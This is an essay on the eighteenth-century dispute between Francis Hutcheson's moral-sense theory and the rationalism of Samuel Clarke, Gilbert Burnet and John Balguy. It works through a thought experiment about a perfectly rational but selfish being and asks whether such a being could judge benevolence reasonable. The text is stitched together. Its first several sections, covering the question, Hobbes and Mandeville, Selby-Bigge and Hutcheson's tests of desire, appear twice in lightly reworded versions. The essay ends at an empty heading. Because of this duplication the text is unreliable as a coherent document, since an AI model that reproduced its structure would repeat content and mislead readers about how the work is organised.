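# Would a selfish but reasoning being see benevolence as reasonable? The eighteenth-century dispute over reason and moral sense

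## The question and the dispute it came from

In the 1720s British and Irish philosophers disagreed about whether reason alone can show that other people's happiness is worth pursuing. Followers of Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and philosopher, thought it could. They held that the faculty that grasps mathematical truths also discovers right and wrong, a view now called moral rationalism. Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746), a Presbyterian minister from Ulster who ran an academy in Dublin, denied that reason alone could show this. He held that moral distinctions depend on feelings and desires, which reasoning could never give to a being that lacked them. Views of this kind are now called sentimentalism.

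An imaginary case isolates the disagreement. Suppose a being reasons perfectly. It makes no mistakes in logic or arithmetic, and it can work out what any action would do to anyone, but the only thing it wants for its own sake is its own happiness. This selfish reasoner has to choose between a small pleasure for itself, such as a good dinner, and sparing a thousand strangers a month of painful illness. It will never meet the strangers, nobody will find out what it chose, and no reward or punishment, in this life or another, depends on the choice. What could it learn about that choice by reasoning?

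The conditions about secrecy and reward are there because Hutcheson, like many of his contemporaries, believed that kindness serves one's own interest. In the preface to *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728) he defends his efforts to prove that "it is our truest Interest to be virtuous." If he was right, a selfish reasoner in ordinary circumstances might well help strangers because doing so benefited it. We still wouldn't know whether it saw any value in their happiness apart from that benefit.

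Even with the case tidied up in this way, "what could it learn?" covers at least four different questions:

1. Would it know the facts about the strangers' happiness, for instance that the illness hurts and that it could prevent it?
2. Would it judge benevolence reasonable? (Benevolence here is the desire for other people's happiness as an end, and not as a means to one's own.)
3. Would anything it knew or judged move it to help?
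4. If nothing did, would it be making a mistake?

The questions of knowledge, judgement, motive and mistake are easy to confuse. For example, someone who says that a perfect reasoner would understand suffering completely and would therefore care about it goes straight from knowledge to motive. Hutcheson describes an observer who has no affection for other people and nothing to hope or fear from them. He writes that this observer would not prefer that people had one sort of moral constitution over another, "tho he might see which were advantageous to them, and which pernicious." That description may be wrong, but it isn't obviously contradictory, so anyone who thinks that the knowledge brings concern with it needs to argue for that claim.

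The opposite error is to infer from the being's indifference that it has made no mistake. A gambler can follow a proof that his system loses, not care, and go on betting, but his indifference doesn't make the bets sound. Much of the disagreement between Hutcheson and the rationalists was about whether the selfish reasoner resembles this gambler.

### The opponent they shared

Neither side thought that human beings are selfish reasoners. They were both writing against people who, as they read them, did think so.

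The main one was Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* appeared in 1651. Hutcheson took Hobbes to have revived an ancient Epicurean doctrine that all the desires of human minds, and indeed "of all thinking Natures, are reducible to Self-Love", the desire for one's own happiness. The doctrine covers approval as well as action. On this account, I admire a generous act because I expect acts of that kind to benefit me, either directly or indirectly through the general state of society. Hutcheson complained that some Christian moralists had kept self-interest as the motive and changed only the reward. One of his targets was the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who held, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, that people would not be virtuous without a belief in divine reward and punishment.

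The more recent provocation came from Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch-born physician in London. His *Fable of the Bees* became notorious when he published a much larger edition in 1723, as Hutcheson's modern editor Aaron Garrett explains in *Hutcheson and the Passions* (2002). Mandeville described man as a compound of passions which govern him by turns "whether he will or no", and he treated virtue as a useful political invention based on self-love. In the subtitle of his first book, Hutcheson promised to defend the Earl of Shaftesbury, the philosopher who had championed the social affections, "against the Author of the Fable of the Bees" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*).

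L. A. Selby-Bigge, who edited a collection of the British moralists, distinguished the satirist's selfish theory from the sceptical philosopher's. The satirist claims only to report how people behave at present, while the philosopher's version rests on a theory of what desire is. Mandeville seems closer to the satirist and Hobbes to the philosopher. The philosopher's version is the one that matters for the selfish reasoner, because if every desire must by its nature aim at the desirer's own pleasure, no being could want strangers' happiness for its own sake, and there would be no point in asking whether reason could recommend it.

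Hutcheson answered mostly by asking readers to examine themselves. If we approve of distant kindnesses because similar ones might benefit us, he asked, why don't we approve in the same way of a man who finds a treasure, since we might find one too? He also proposed a test for desire, in which God tells you that you are about to stop existing but lets you decide, as your last act, whether your children, your friends and your country will be happy or miserable. Someone who wanted their happiness only for the pleasure of thinking about it would have only a moment's pleasure left to gain, so he ought to be nearly indifferent. Hutcheson was sure that any good man would care as much as he ever had.

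An egoist could reply that this last concern is a confused habit of mind, like a miser's wish for his fortune to keep growing after his death. Hutcheson answered that reflection ought to dissolve a mere habit, but in this case it makes the desire stronger. I think most readers will side with him, though the argument depends on what people find when they examine their own desires. At most, it shows that human beings have benevolence, not where they got it. A rationalist could accept the whole argument and add that they got it by seeing the truth.

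## The question and the dispute it came from

In the 1720s a number of British and Irish philosophers disagreed about whether reason alone can show that other people's happiness is worth pursuing. The followers of Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and philosopher, thought it can. They held that the faculty that grasps mathematical truths also discovers right and wrong, which philosophers now call moral rationalism. Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746), a Presbyterian minister from Ulster who ran an academy in Dublin, denied that reason alone can show this. He thought moral distinctions depend on feelings and desires, which reasoning could never give to a being that lacked them. Philosophers now call this kind of view sentimentalism.

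An imaginary case isolates the disagreement. A being we can call the selfish reasoner reasons perfectly. It makes no mistakes in logic or arithmetic, and it can work out what any action would do to anyone. But the only thing it wants for its own sake is its own happiness. It has to choose between a small pleasure for itself, such as a good dinner, and sparing a thousand strangers a month of painful illness. It will never meet the strangers, nobody will find out what it chose, and no reward or punishment, in this life or another, depends on the choice. What could it learn about that choice by reasoning?

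The conditions about secrecy and reward are there because Hutcheson, like many of his contemporaries, believed that being kind is in a person's own interest. In the preface to *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728), he defends his efforts to prove that "it is our truest Interest to be virtuous." If he was right, a selfish reasoner in ordinary circumstances might well help strangers for its own benefit, which would leave open whether it saw any other reason to care about their happiness.

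Even with the case tidied up in this way, "what could it learn?" covers at least four different questions:

1. Would it know the facts about the strangers' happiness, for instance that the illness hurts and that it could prevent it?
2. Would it judge benevolence reasonable? (Benevolence here is the desire for other people's happiness as an end, and not as a means to one's own.)
3. Would anything it knew or judged move it to help?
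4. If nothing did, would it be making a mistake?

The questions of knowledge, judgement, motive and mistake are separate but easy to confuse. For example, someone who says that a perfect reasoner would care about suffering because it would understand suffering completely is inferring a motive from knowledge alone. Hutcheson describes an observer who has no affection for other people and nothing to hope or fear from them. Such an observer, he writes, would not prefer that people had one moral constitution over another, "tho he might see which were advantageous to them, and which pernicious." This description may be wrong, but it isn't obviously contradictory, and anyone who thinks that such knowledge brings concern with it needs to argue for that.

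The opposite error is to infer from the being's indifference that it has made no mistake. A gambler can follow a proof that his system loses and go on betting anyway, but his indifference doesn't make the bets sound. Much of the disagreement between Hutcheson and the rationalists was about whether the selfish reasoner resembles this gambler.

### The opponent they shared

Neither side thought that human beings are selfish reasoners. Both were writing against people who, as they read them, did think so.

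The chief of these was Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* appeared in 1651. Hutcheson took Hobbes to have revived the ancient Epicurean doctrine that all the desires of human minds, and indeed "of all thinking Natures, are reducible to Self-Love", the desire for one's own happiness. The doctrine also holds that people admire generous acts because they expect such acts to benefit them, either directly or through their effects on society. Hutcheson complained that some Christian moralists had kept self-interest as the motive and changed only the reward. He also criticized the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who held, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, that people would not be virtuous without a belief in divine reward and punishment.

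The more recent provocation came from Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch-born physician in London. His *Fable of the Bees* became notorious when he published a much larger edition in 1723, as Hutcheson's modern editor Aaron Garrett explains in *Hutcheson and the Passions* (2002). Mandeville described man as a compound of passions that govern him by turns "whether he will or no", and he treated virtue as a useful political invention based on self-love. In the subtitle of his first book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, Hutcheson promised to defend the Earl of Shaftesbury, the philosopher who had championed the social affections, "against the Author of the Fable of the Bees".

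Hobbes and Mandeville pose different threats. L. A. Selby-Bigge, who edited a collection of the British moralists, distinguished two kinds of selfish theory. The satirist claims only to report how people behave at present, while the sceptical philosopher relies on a theory of what desire is. Mandeville seems closer to the satirist and Hobbes to the philosopher. The philosopher's version is the one that matters for the selfish reasoner. If every desire must by its nature aim at the desirer's own pleasure, then no being could want the strangers' happiness for its own sake, and there would be little point in asking whether reason could recommend it.

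Hutcheson answered mostly by asking readers to examine themselves. If we approve of distant kindnesses because similar ones might benefit us, he asked, why don't we also approve of a man who finds a treasure, since we might find one too? He also proposed a test for desire. Suppose God tells you that you are about to stop existing, but lets you decide, as your last act, whether your children, your friends and your country will be happy or miserable. Someone who wanted them to be happy only for the pleasure of thinking about it would have just a moment's pleasure left to gain, so he ought to be nearly indifferent. Hutcheson was sure that any good man would care as much as he ever had.

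An egoist could reply that this last concern is a confused habit of mind, like a miser's wish for his fortune to keep growing after his death. Hutcheson answered that reflection ought to dissolve a mere habit, but here it strengthens the desire. Most readers will probably side with him, though his argument depends on what people find when they examine their own minds. At most, it shows that human beings have benevolence, but it doesn't show where they got it. A rationalist could accept the whole argument and add that they got it by seeing the truth.

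### The moral sense

Hutcheson's account of moral approval first appeared in 1725, in a book of two treatises. The first is about beauty, and the order is probably deliberate. Wolfgang Leidhold, the book's modern editor, suggests that Hutcheson wanted to establish the idea of additional senses on a less controversial subject before applying it to morals.

Hutcheson argued from taste. In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, he observes that some people hear well enough to tell which of two notes is higher or louder, yet get no pleasure from a composition. We say that they lack a good ear. Similarly, a learned collector may know the form of every leaf, root and seed, yet take much less delight in the landscape than a poet who knows far less botany. A person can also measure a building to a tenth of an inch and not see its beauty. Perceiving beauty therefore requires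 something besides accurate information, which Hutcheson called an internal sense.

His second reason for using the word "sense" was that the will has no control over the result. A man offered the whole world to find an ugly object beautiful could be persuaded to say he did, but he could not make himself see it that way.

The treatise on virtue applies this to conduct. In Jonathan Bennett's modernised version, *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (2011), Hutcheson compares a generous friend with a good vegetable garden. Both bring us advantages, but we feel differently about them, so he argues that approval must be more than a perception of advantage. He also compares two men who do us the same service, one because he delights in our happiness and the other from self-interest or under constraint. We feel differently about the two men even though we benefit equally. Hutcheson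 concludes that we have a natural power, the moral sense, to feel approval of kind affections and disapproval of their opposites, independently of the will and of any prospect of gain. He denies that it involves innate ideas or built-in knowledge of moral rules. In a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, it is only a determination of our minds "to receive amiable or disagreeable Ideas of Actions" when we observe them.

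The analogy suggests that Hutcheson would compare the selfish reasoner to the collector with the complete catalogue. The reasoner can count the strangers and estimate their pain precisely, but it lacks the sense by which the rest of us find helping them admirable. The analogy also creates a problem for Hutcheson, who says that without a mind that had a sense of beauty he cannot see how objects could "be call'd beautiful." If virtue works the same way, it seems that creatures with a different sense would have had a different morality. John Balguy, a clergyman on Clarke's side, made this objection in 1728.

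Hutcheson distinguished the moral sense from what he called the public sense, our tendency to be pleased at other people's happiness and uneasy at their misery. He noticed that many people feel strongly for their friends without ever reflecting on anybody's virtue. The description of the selfish reasoner specifies what it wants but not which of these senses it has. If it had both, it might help the strangers in order to enjoy their relief and its own good character. It would still be acting from self-love, but it would have more pleasures to pursue. To see what reason can do by itself, we can suppose that the selfish reasoner has neither sense.

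### What the words meant

Several key terms have changed meaning since the 1720s, and some of the arguments look worse than they are if one reads those terms in their modern senses.

Hutcheson defines "reason" as "our Power of finding out true Propositions". This narrow definition doesn't settle the dispute in his favor, because Clarke's followers believed that some true propositions are moral ones and that we discover them by reason, as we do the others.

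In the eighteenth century, "affection" meant a desire or a settled disposition to desire, rather than the fondness it suggests today. Hutcheson would have preferred to confine the word to desire and aversion, but he included joy and sorrow because common usage did. He used "passion" when a confused bodily agitation was also present, which can stop a person from deliberating at all. Affections can occur without this agitation. He thought that the desire for universal happiness is usually calm, and that an angel with no personal dealings with mankind might have it. Morality could therefore depend on affection without depending on agitation. Self-love is also an affection, and it too can be calm. In these discussions, "selfish" described desires for what a person takes to be his own advantage, and it carried no reproach.

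"Sense" was a similarly broad word. Hutcheson applied it to any determination of the mind to receive ideas, and to feel pleasure or pain, independently of the will. He saw no reason to stop at the usual five senses and said one could as easily defend seven or ten.

An "ultimate end" is something a being desires for its own sake. A man may want money because it buys comfort, and comfort because it is pleasant, but he can give no further reason. Hutcheson credits the distinction between ultimate and subordinate ends to Aristotle. He adds that nobody needs a single end, such as the greatest possible sum of happiness, for the sake of which they desire everything else. Each separate pleasure can be an ultimate end, and so can the happiness of each person one cares about. The selfish reasoner's ultimate ends are all pleasures of its own, so if it wants its cook to stay healthy, that is only because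 it wants the dinners the cook makes.

### From the *London Journal* to the *Illustrations*

The dispute with the rationalists began in 1725 when, as Garrett relates, Hutcheson sent the *London Journal* an anonymous letter praising his own book. Gilbert Burnet, a chaplain to George I and a bishop's son, replied sceptically under the name Philaretus. He asked how anyone could tell that the moral sense was not deceiving us without confirming it by reason. The two men exchanged public letters between April and December, with Hutcheson writing as Philanthropus.

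Hutcheson was unhappy with his replies to Burnet, which he later admitted showed "too visible Marks of the Hurry" in which he had written them. He wrote privately to propose a quieter correspondence, but Burnet died in 1726 before anything came of it. Hutcheson then worked his replies and objections he had met in conversation into the *Illustrations on the Moral Sense*, which he published in 1728 in the same volume as the *Essay*.

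Hutcheson opened the *Illustrations* by separating what leads us to choose an action from what leads us to approve of one, which he thought his critics had mixed up. We often do things we disapprove of, and we approve of deeds done before we were born, where we had nothing to choose. Choosing and approving correspond only roughly to the questions of motive and judgement, because for Hutcheson approval is, or at least comes with, a kind of pleasure, whereas a rationalist would describe it as reaching a conclusion. From this division Hutcheson argued that reasons for choosing presuppose affections, and that reasons for approving presuppose a moral sense.

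Still, Hutcheson did not regard the rationalists as enemies. He says in the preface that he isn't trying to overturn their theories, only to show that they take the moral sense for granted, and he hopefully reports that some of his opponents "seem convinc'd of a moral Sense" already. He was overstating the agreement a little. Burnet was willing to speak of a moral sense, but on Garrett's account he meant reason by it, so the agreement was partly verbal. But both sides did reject egoism, and the egoists noticed. In 1726 John Clarke, a schoolmaster in Hull, attacked Hutcheson and Samuel Clarke together and argued that pleasure is the only thing anyone desires. Both sides could reply that people really do care about others for their own sake, and that they are right to. They disagreed about whether reason could establish that caring about others in this way is right.

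The argument continued for the rest of the century, and these are the later works that carried it furthest:

- 1728: John Balguy, *The Foundation of Moral Goodness*, a rationalist reply to Hutcheson.
- 1739–40: David Hume, *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which takes Hutcheson's side on reason and motive and goes further.
- 1758: Richard Price, *A Review of the Principal Questions and Difficulties in Morals*, a restatement of rationalism by a Welsh Dissenting minister.
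- 1785: Immanuel Kant, *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, which seeks the basis of morality in practical reason.
- 1788: Thomas Reid, *Essays on the Active Powers of Man*, in which a Scottish critic of Hume argues that reason does set some of our ends.

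## The rationalist answer: Clarke, Burnet and Balguy

In 1725 Burnet wrote to the *London Journal* to defend a moral theory that Samuel Clarke had preached at St Paul's Cathedral twenty years earlier. Clarke gave two series of sermons there, in 1704 and 1705, in a lectureship founded by the chemist Robert Boyle. A later edition prints them together as *A Discourse Concerning the Being and Attributes of God*, and his ethics is in the second series. He argues that some ways of acting are fit and reasonable in themselves, and that every rational being ought to act in those ways even if God had not commanded them, and even if that being had nothing to gain, now or later.

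So Clarke would have accepted the conditions about secrecy and reward. He borrows a very similar case from Cicero, in which a man could take all his neighbour's wealth with the smallest movement of a finger, and neither God nor anyone else would ever suspect him. Clarke agrees with Cicero that a good man would think he ought not to do it. The selfish reasoner is not a good man, so Clarke needs to show that it would reach the same conclusion using the faculty it uses for arithmetic.

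### From the natures of things to fitness

Clarke starts from a claim that hardly anyone would dispute, that things have different natures and so stand in relations to one another. One number is larger than another, and a creature depends on its creator, who gets nothing from it in return. Clarke then claims that because of these relations some things suit each other and others don't, and he calls this suitability fitness. He finds it in geometry, where some figures agree with one another, and in mechanics, where the effect of one weight on another varies with their distances. He also finds it in conduct, arguing that since people depend on God for everything, it is fit that they honour him and unfit that they defy him.

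Clarke's examples of how people treat one another are the ones that bear on the selfish reasoner. He thinks it more fit that everyone try to promote the welfare of all than that everyone plot the ruin of all. He also thinks it more fit to save an innocent man who is in one's power than to let him die, even if one never promised him anything. The thousand strangers are in much the same position as this man, though their illness won't kill them.

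Clarke needed to explain how describing relations could lead to recommending actions. A key fits a lock, and arsenic is fit for poisoning people, but it doesn't follow from either fact that anyone should do anything. Hutcheson pressed this objection at length. Sheridan (2007), in *The Metaphysical Morality of Francis Hutcheson*, gives background that makes Clarke's move seem less abrupt. Clarke believed that God chose what to create with a view to the beauty, order and well-being of the whole, so even in the physical world fitness was a matter of how things ought to go together. Human beings differ only in that they can refuse to play their part. Clarke compares a rational creature that makes no return to its creator with a tree that has good soil, rain and sun but never puts out a leaf.

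If a selfish reasoner does not share this picture of the universe, Clarke has to rely on the examples themselves, which he calls "notoriously plain and self-evident."

Clarke has one argument for people who find nothing self-evident here. Hobbes held that nothing is just or unjust until people make agreements, and that it is reasonable for them to make agreements because otherwise they would destroy each other. Clarke answers that if mutual destruction is bad enough to make an agreement reasonable, then destroying each other was already unreasonable before anyone agreed to anything. This is a good argument against the view that all reasons come from agreements, but a weaker one against selfishness. Everyone in Hobbes's state of nature has a selfish reason to want the war to end, since he might die in it. The selfish reasoner could accept all this and still see no reason to care about strangers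 whose suffering doesn't affect it.

### What the comparison with mathematics is for

Clarke keeps coming back to mathematics, and he uses the comparison to make several separate points.

Clarke holds that nobody's will can change what is fit. God decides which things exist, but not their proportions once they exist. Clarke writes that God commands what is good because it is good, just as we see a thing because it is visible.

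He also uses the comparison to explain how we know what is fit. Anyone who understands the terms of a geometrical proof has to agree with it, and Clarke thinks that anyone who considers the rules of right fairly has to agree with them too. He cites Plato's observation that an uneducated young man will give true answers about geometry if asked the right questions, and he thinks the same is true of right and wrong. Plato concluded that the young man was remembering a previous life. Clarke thinks instead that unprejudiced people agree because the truths are in the things themselves, and he doesn't think the ideas are innate either.

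Finally, the comparison is meant to show what kind of mistake wrongdoing is. For Clarke, a person who knowingly acts unjustly is trying to make things be what they are not, like someone who insists that a whole is not equal to its parts. He admits one difference, which is that our nature compels us to assent to a plain truth, but we can refuse to act on one even when we have a duty to. Sheridan calls the necessity involved in fitness "normative", meaning that it concerns what free beings ought to do without forcing them to do it.

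This admission separates two of the questions we started with. Clarke can say that the selfish reasoner would certainly judge benevolence reasonable without saying that it would certainly help others.

### Equity and benevolence

Clarke derives our duties to other people from two rules. One, the rule of equity, is that we should deal with others as we could reasonably expect them to deal with us in similar circumstances. He argues for it from symmetry. Whatever relation one man bears to another, the other would bear to him if they changed places. So if I judge it reasonable for you to do something for me, the same judgement commits me to saying that it is reasonable for me to do it for you in a similar case. Denying this would be like saying that two and three are equal to five but five is not equal to two and three. He writes that iniquity is "the very same in action as falsity or contradiction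 in theory".

Clarke's rule of equity asks us to treat others as we would judge reasonable in their place, which isn't quite the same as treating them as we would like to be treated. A criminal in the dock would like to go free, and so would a magistrate who imagined himself there. Clarke tells the magistrate to ignore what fear or self-love would make him want in the criminal's place, and to consider what reason and the public good would oblige him to acknowledge as fit. The rule therefore doesn't require magistrates to free criminals, but it also can't be applied until somebody has judged that something is reasonable.

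The rule of benevolence is that we should try to promote everyone's happiness as far as we can. Clarke argues that if what is good is fit to be done, then the greatest good is always the fittest to be chosen. He adds that God, who makes no mistakes, always does what is best for the whole creation, so every rational creature ought to do as much good to its fellow creatures as its powers and station allow. A selfish reasoner could easily calculate that a thousand people being ill for a month amounts to more than eighty years of illness, and compare that with one dinner.

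The difficulty is in the word "good". If a good thing means a thing worth choosing, then of course the greatest good is the most worth choosing. But the selfish reasoner has admitted only that health would be good for the strangers. Clarke needs the further claim that whatever is good for somebody is, to that extent, worth choosing for anybody, and he doesn't argue for it separately. (Henry Sidgwick gave the argument a more careful form in the nineteenth century.)

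Clarke has a second argument for benevolence, which he credits to Cicero. People naturally love themselves, then their children, then their relations and friends. Because they can't live comfortably without each other's help, their affections spread to towns and nations, and ought eventually to include all mankind. This is an attractive account of human beings, but it doesn't give the selfish reasoner a reason to be benevolent, because he has no such affections to extend and doesn't need anything from strangers.

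Clarke did not think that right and wrong are founded on usefulness, though he thought the good of the whole creation always coincides with what is right. In very many cases, he says, only an infinite understanding could work out what is good for the whole, and governments that talk about the public good usually mean the good of their own nation. Someone who breaks a promise to a robber because it is useful will soon find it useful to break promises to heretics. But in the dinner case the calculation is easy and no promise is broken, so the two rules lead to the same conclusion.

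William Wollaston, another rationalist, took the idea that wrongdoing is a kind of falsehood more literally than Clarke did. Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, summarises his theory as the view that actions signify propositions, just as sentences do, and that virtuous acts signify true ones. Wollaston's example, which Selby-Bigge reprints in *British Moralists vol. 2*, is a body of soldiers who fire on another body as it approaches. By firing they declare that the others are enemies, which is false if they are not. The main difficulty with the theory is that it often assumes what it is meant to explain. A thief who pockets a watch may be declaring that it is his, but this is false only because somebody else already has a right to it. The selfish reasoner also doesn't need to declare anything false, since it could admit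 that the strangers are in great pain and say that it won't help them.

### Why some people reject the rules

If fitness is as obvious as arithmetic, Clarke has to explain why people disagree about it. Part of his answer is that some cases are hard. A painter can shade one colour into another so gradually that nobody can find the boundary, but red and blue are still different colours. In plain cases, he thinks a rational creature would act against fitness only if it had carelessly misunderstood the matter, or if some passion, partial affection or private interest had overruled what it knew.

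Travellers had reported that whole nations knew nothing of morality. Clarke doubted the reports and said that they would prove little even if true, since many nations also don't know that a square is double a triangle of the same base and height. But he said it would be "a weighty objection" if there were "a nation of rational and considerate persons" whose moral notions were universally and directly contrary to his.

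Being rational and having considered everything does not by itself make the selfish reasoner a citizen of that nation, because the description of the case specifies only what the being wants and leaves open what it would judge. Clarke can say that it would judge as we do and then act against its own judgement. He calls a person in that state "necessarily self-condemned", and thinks the state is common.

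He gives a good deal of evidence that it is common. People praise virtues they don't practise. Readers of history take sides between people who died long ago. A man who profits from someone's treachery still dislikes the traitor. The most hardened robber would rather get the same money without committing murder, even if he knew he would never be punished.

Hutcheson could have used nearly all of this evidence to support a moral sense, and he did use some of it. It supports the view, which both sides held, that human beings distinguish right from wrong, but it doesn't show which faculty they use. In the robber's case, a selfish reasoner could get the same sum of money with or without a murder. If everything else that affects its own happiness were equal, it would have no preference. If Clarke is right that no man would be indifferent, then no man is a selfish reasoner. We still don't know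 whether a selfish reasoner could find a reason to prefer the option without the murder.

Clarke's view of motive is bolder than his view of judgement. He thinks the will naturally follows the understanding unless something obstructs it. His model is God, who has no superior to obey and no happiness to gain, but always does what is fittest because he knows what it is and nothing corrupts him. On this view, a rational being needs no extra desire to act on what it knows. The selfish reasoner's self-love is an obstruction, and Clarke would count it as a case of "unreasonable self-will".

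The example of God doesn't establish this claim, because a critic can say that God acts well out of benevolence and would not act at all if he had only knowledge. Clarke also concedes a lot to self-love when he discusses rewards. He criticizes the Stoics for teaching that virtue is enough to make a man happy under any suffering. He says that people will not generally give up all their comforts, and even their lives, without hope of a future recompense, and that "it is not very reasonable to be expected they should". He is more naturally read here as describing how much people can bear than as granting self-love a rational claim of its own, since he insists in the same passage that virtue deserves to be chosen for its own sake. In any case, the concession is about great sacrifices, so it doesn't excuse a selfish reasoner who only has to give up a dinner.

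### Burnet's question

Clarke tried to show that reason can discover right and wrong, and Burnet asked whether anything other than reason could.

He worried that the moral sense might deceive us, so he demanded "some further test" of the pleasure it gives. He thought something prior to the pleasure had to justify it. In a letter quoted by Boeker (2022) in *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense*, he said that without such a test he could not enjoy the pleasure free from "a secret uneasiness arising from my suspicions of its not being right".

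He supported this with an argument about where justifications end. Take a moral claim, ask what it depends on, and keep asking until you can't go any further. Someone who wants to help the strangers might say that they are in pain. Asked why that matters, he might say that he pities them, or he might say that it is better for people not to suffer. Burnet thought that an answer of the first sort, which ends in an affection or a moral sense, leaves us with something unproved and uncertain, on which we can't build a demonstration. If we go back to reason instead, we reach a principle that is self-evident. (The strangers are our example, and not Burnet's.)

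A defender of the moral sense can reply that both analyses stop somewhere, and that if Burnet may ask what justifies a feeling, others may ask what justifies his principle. I think Burnet has a partial answer. A principle is a claim that can be true or false, and sometimes we can see that it is true by understanding it. We can still ask whether we ought to trust a pleasure, since it isn't a claim whose truth we could see in this way. But it doesn't follow that the question has an answer, or that reason would supply it. Hutcheson replied that reason also corrects our mistakes about colours, and nobody concludes that we get the idea of colour from reason.

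Burnet said that he was suspicious of every pleasure until he was satisfied that it was a reasonable one. This test also applies to a selfish being's own pleasures, such as a good dinner. If the being demands proof that other people's happiness is worth pursuing but has never asked for proof that its own is, it has not examined its aims thoroughly.

Burnet accepted that people have kind feelings, and he thought that natural affections tend to agree with reason because the Creator designed them well. But Tilley explains that when Burnet spoke of a moral sense, he reversed Hutcheson's order. A person first judges by reason that an act is good, and the judgement then causes pleasure, as judgements on other subjects can. It seems to follow that a being without public affections could still make the judgement, since on this account the affections don't supply it. The being might even then be pleased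 by the thought of the strangers' recovery.

That pleasure wouldn't be enough for Burnet's side, though, because helping in order to enjoy it would still be self-love. For the being to be truly benevolent, the judgement would have to move it directly, without relying on an existing desire. Clarke certainly believed this could happen. Burnet seems to have agreed, since he followed Clarke in ethics and, according to Tilley, Hutcheson wrote his famous pages on what moves us to act mainly to answer Burnet's objections.

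Rationalism doesn't require that a selfish reasoner who sees benevolence as reasonable be moved to act on it. Tilley defines the theory by its view of the faculty we judge with and by the claim that we approve of actions for their reasonableness or fitness. Neither part is about motive. A more cautious rationalist could say that the selfish reasoner sees that it should help but feels no inclination to.

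### Balguy and Cockburn on arbitrary morality

The complaint that a moral sense would make virtue arbitrary comes from Balguy's *The foundation of moral goodness*, which he published anonymously as "a clergyman".

Hutcheson thought that God gave us our moral sense. Presumably God could have given us one that took pleasure in cruelty, and it would seem to follow that cruelty would have been virtuous. Clarke had already used a similar argument against people who think that laws create right and wrong. If nothing is good or bad before there are laws, then no law can be better than another, and there is no reason to make one law rather than its opposite. Likewise, if nothing is good or bad until some being has a moral sense, God had no moral reason to give us the one we have.

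Hutcheson had a reply, which starts from God's own benevolence. But the objection shows what rationalists found intolerable in his theory, and a rational being without natural affection makes the problem clearest. If virtue depends on kind affections, and this being never had any, then it seems to be outside morality altogether, like a shark. We could dislike it and lock it up, but we couldn't tell it that it had overlooked something. On the rationalist view we could, because it has reason, the only faculty it needs to see what is right. This is a real advantage only if reason can in fact show what is right. Otherwise, wanting to criticize the being doesn't give us grounds for doing so.

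Catharine Trotter Cockburn, a philosopher who defended fitness in the 1740s, argued that fitness doesn't depend on God's choice. God can choose whether to create a kind of being, but he can't give beings of that kind different relations, because they would then be beings of another kind. She rejected a moral sense if it meant a "blind instinct" that acts without judgement, by a sort of taste. The uneasiness we feel when we do wrong is "a consequence of the obligation, not the foundation of it", she wrote in a passage that Boeker quotes, since we can't condemn ourselves unless we already think that we have broken some obligation. So a being without that instinct could still have obligations and, for Cockburn, a conscience, since conscience depends on judgement.

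### Can the selfish reasoner escape the equity rule?

Of all these arguments, equity looks the most promising against the selfish reasoner, because it starts from something the being might already believe. Suppose that the selfish reasoner has fallen ill, and that one of the strangers could spare it a month of pain by giving up a dinner. It would certainly want the stranger to do so. Clarke's argument would then go like this:

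1. The selfish reasoner judges that the stranger has a reason to help it.
2. The reason comes from the circumstances (the pain, the small cost, the power to help) and not from who happens to be in which position.
3. In the original case the circumstances are the same, with the positions reversed.
4. So the selfish reasoner has a reason to help the strangers.

The problem is the opening premise. The selfish reasoner wants help, but it doesn't have to judge that anyone has a reason to provide it. A chess player wants her opponent to blunder but doesn't think he has any reason to. The selfish reasoner could think about the stranger in the same way. It could even adopt a general principle that each being has reason to pursue only its own happiness. This principle treats everyone alike, so it passes Clarke's test of symmetry. And Clarke can't appeal to what the selfish reasoner would like the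 stranger to do, because he has told the magistrate that such wishes don't count.

A rationalist can point out how much the selfish reasoner has to give up. Clarke observes that people who cheat and oppress others are quick to demand equity when they are wronged themselves. The selfish reasoner could never do that. If somebody robbed it and got away with it, it could regret the loss and take precautions, but it would have to admit that the robber had acted reasonably. Few human egoists could keep this up for long, so most of them probably do contradict themselves under the equity rule. That objection doesn't apply to the selfish reasoner, which is consistent by definition.

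The better reply is to ask the being whether it judges that it has a reason to relieve its own pain or just wants the pain to stop. If it just wants the pain to stop, it has no opinion about whether anything is worth pursuing, including its own happiness. The equity rule then doesn't apply to it, but it can no longer claim that selfishness is reasonable and benevolence isn't, and it still hasn't answered Burnet's question.

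Suppose instead that the selfish reasoner does judge that it has a reason. If the reason is how the pain feels, the strangers' pain feels the same way, and the equity argument has the premise it was missing. To resist the argument, the reasoner has to say that the reason is that the pain is its own.

This objection has some force, especially against Clarke. On his theory, relations make a difference to what is fit, and parents don't owe every child what they owe their own. Being the one who feels a pain is also a relation, and a very close one. The rationalist has to claim that my pain gives other people a reason to relieve it, even if this relation gives me an extra reason. That may be true, but someone who denies it doesn't contradict himself as he would by denying that two and three make five. The argument from symmetry therefore doesn't establish the rule of benevolence, and the rationalist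 is relying on the claim that we can simply see the rule to be true.

The rationalist can say that mathematicians also have to start from things they simply see, a point Richard Price later emphasized. But a man who denied that a whole is equal to its parts would soon make errors in measuring a field or dividing a bill, and he would recognize them as errors when we showed him. The selfish reasoner can deny that the strangers' health is worth a dinner and still measure every field correctly. The rationalist may fairly answer that nobody claimed moral truths were useful for measuring fields, and that the selfish reasoner has made only one mistake, the one about the strangers.

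## Hutcheson's answer: reasons presuppose affections and a moral sense

The rationalist concluded that the selfish reasoner's only mistake is to miss a truth about the strangers. Hutcheson asks which truth that is. In the first section of the *Illustrations* (as reproduced by the Online Library of Liberty), he reviews the truths that people had offered as reasons for pursuing the public good. He argues that none of them would lead anyone to choose to help others without some prior desire, or to approve of helping them without a moral sense.

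### As many truths about robbery as about honesty

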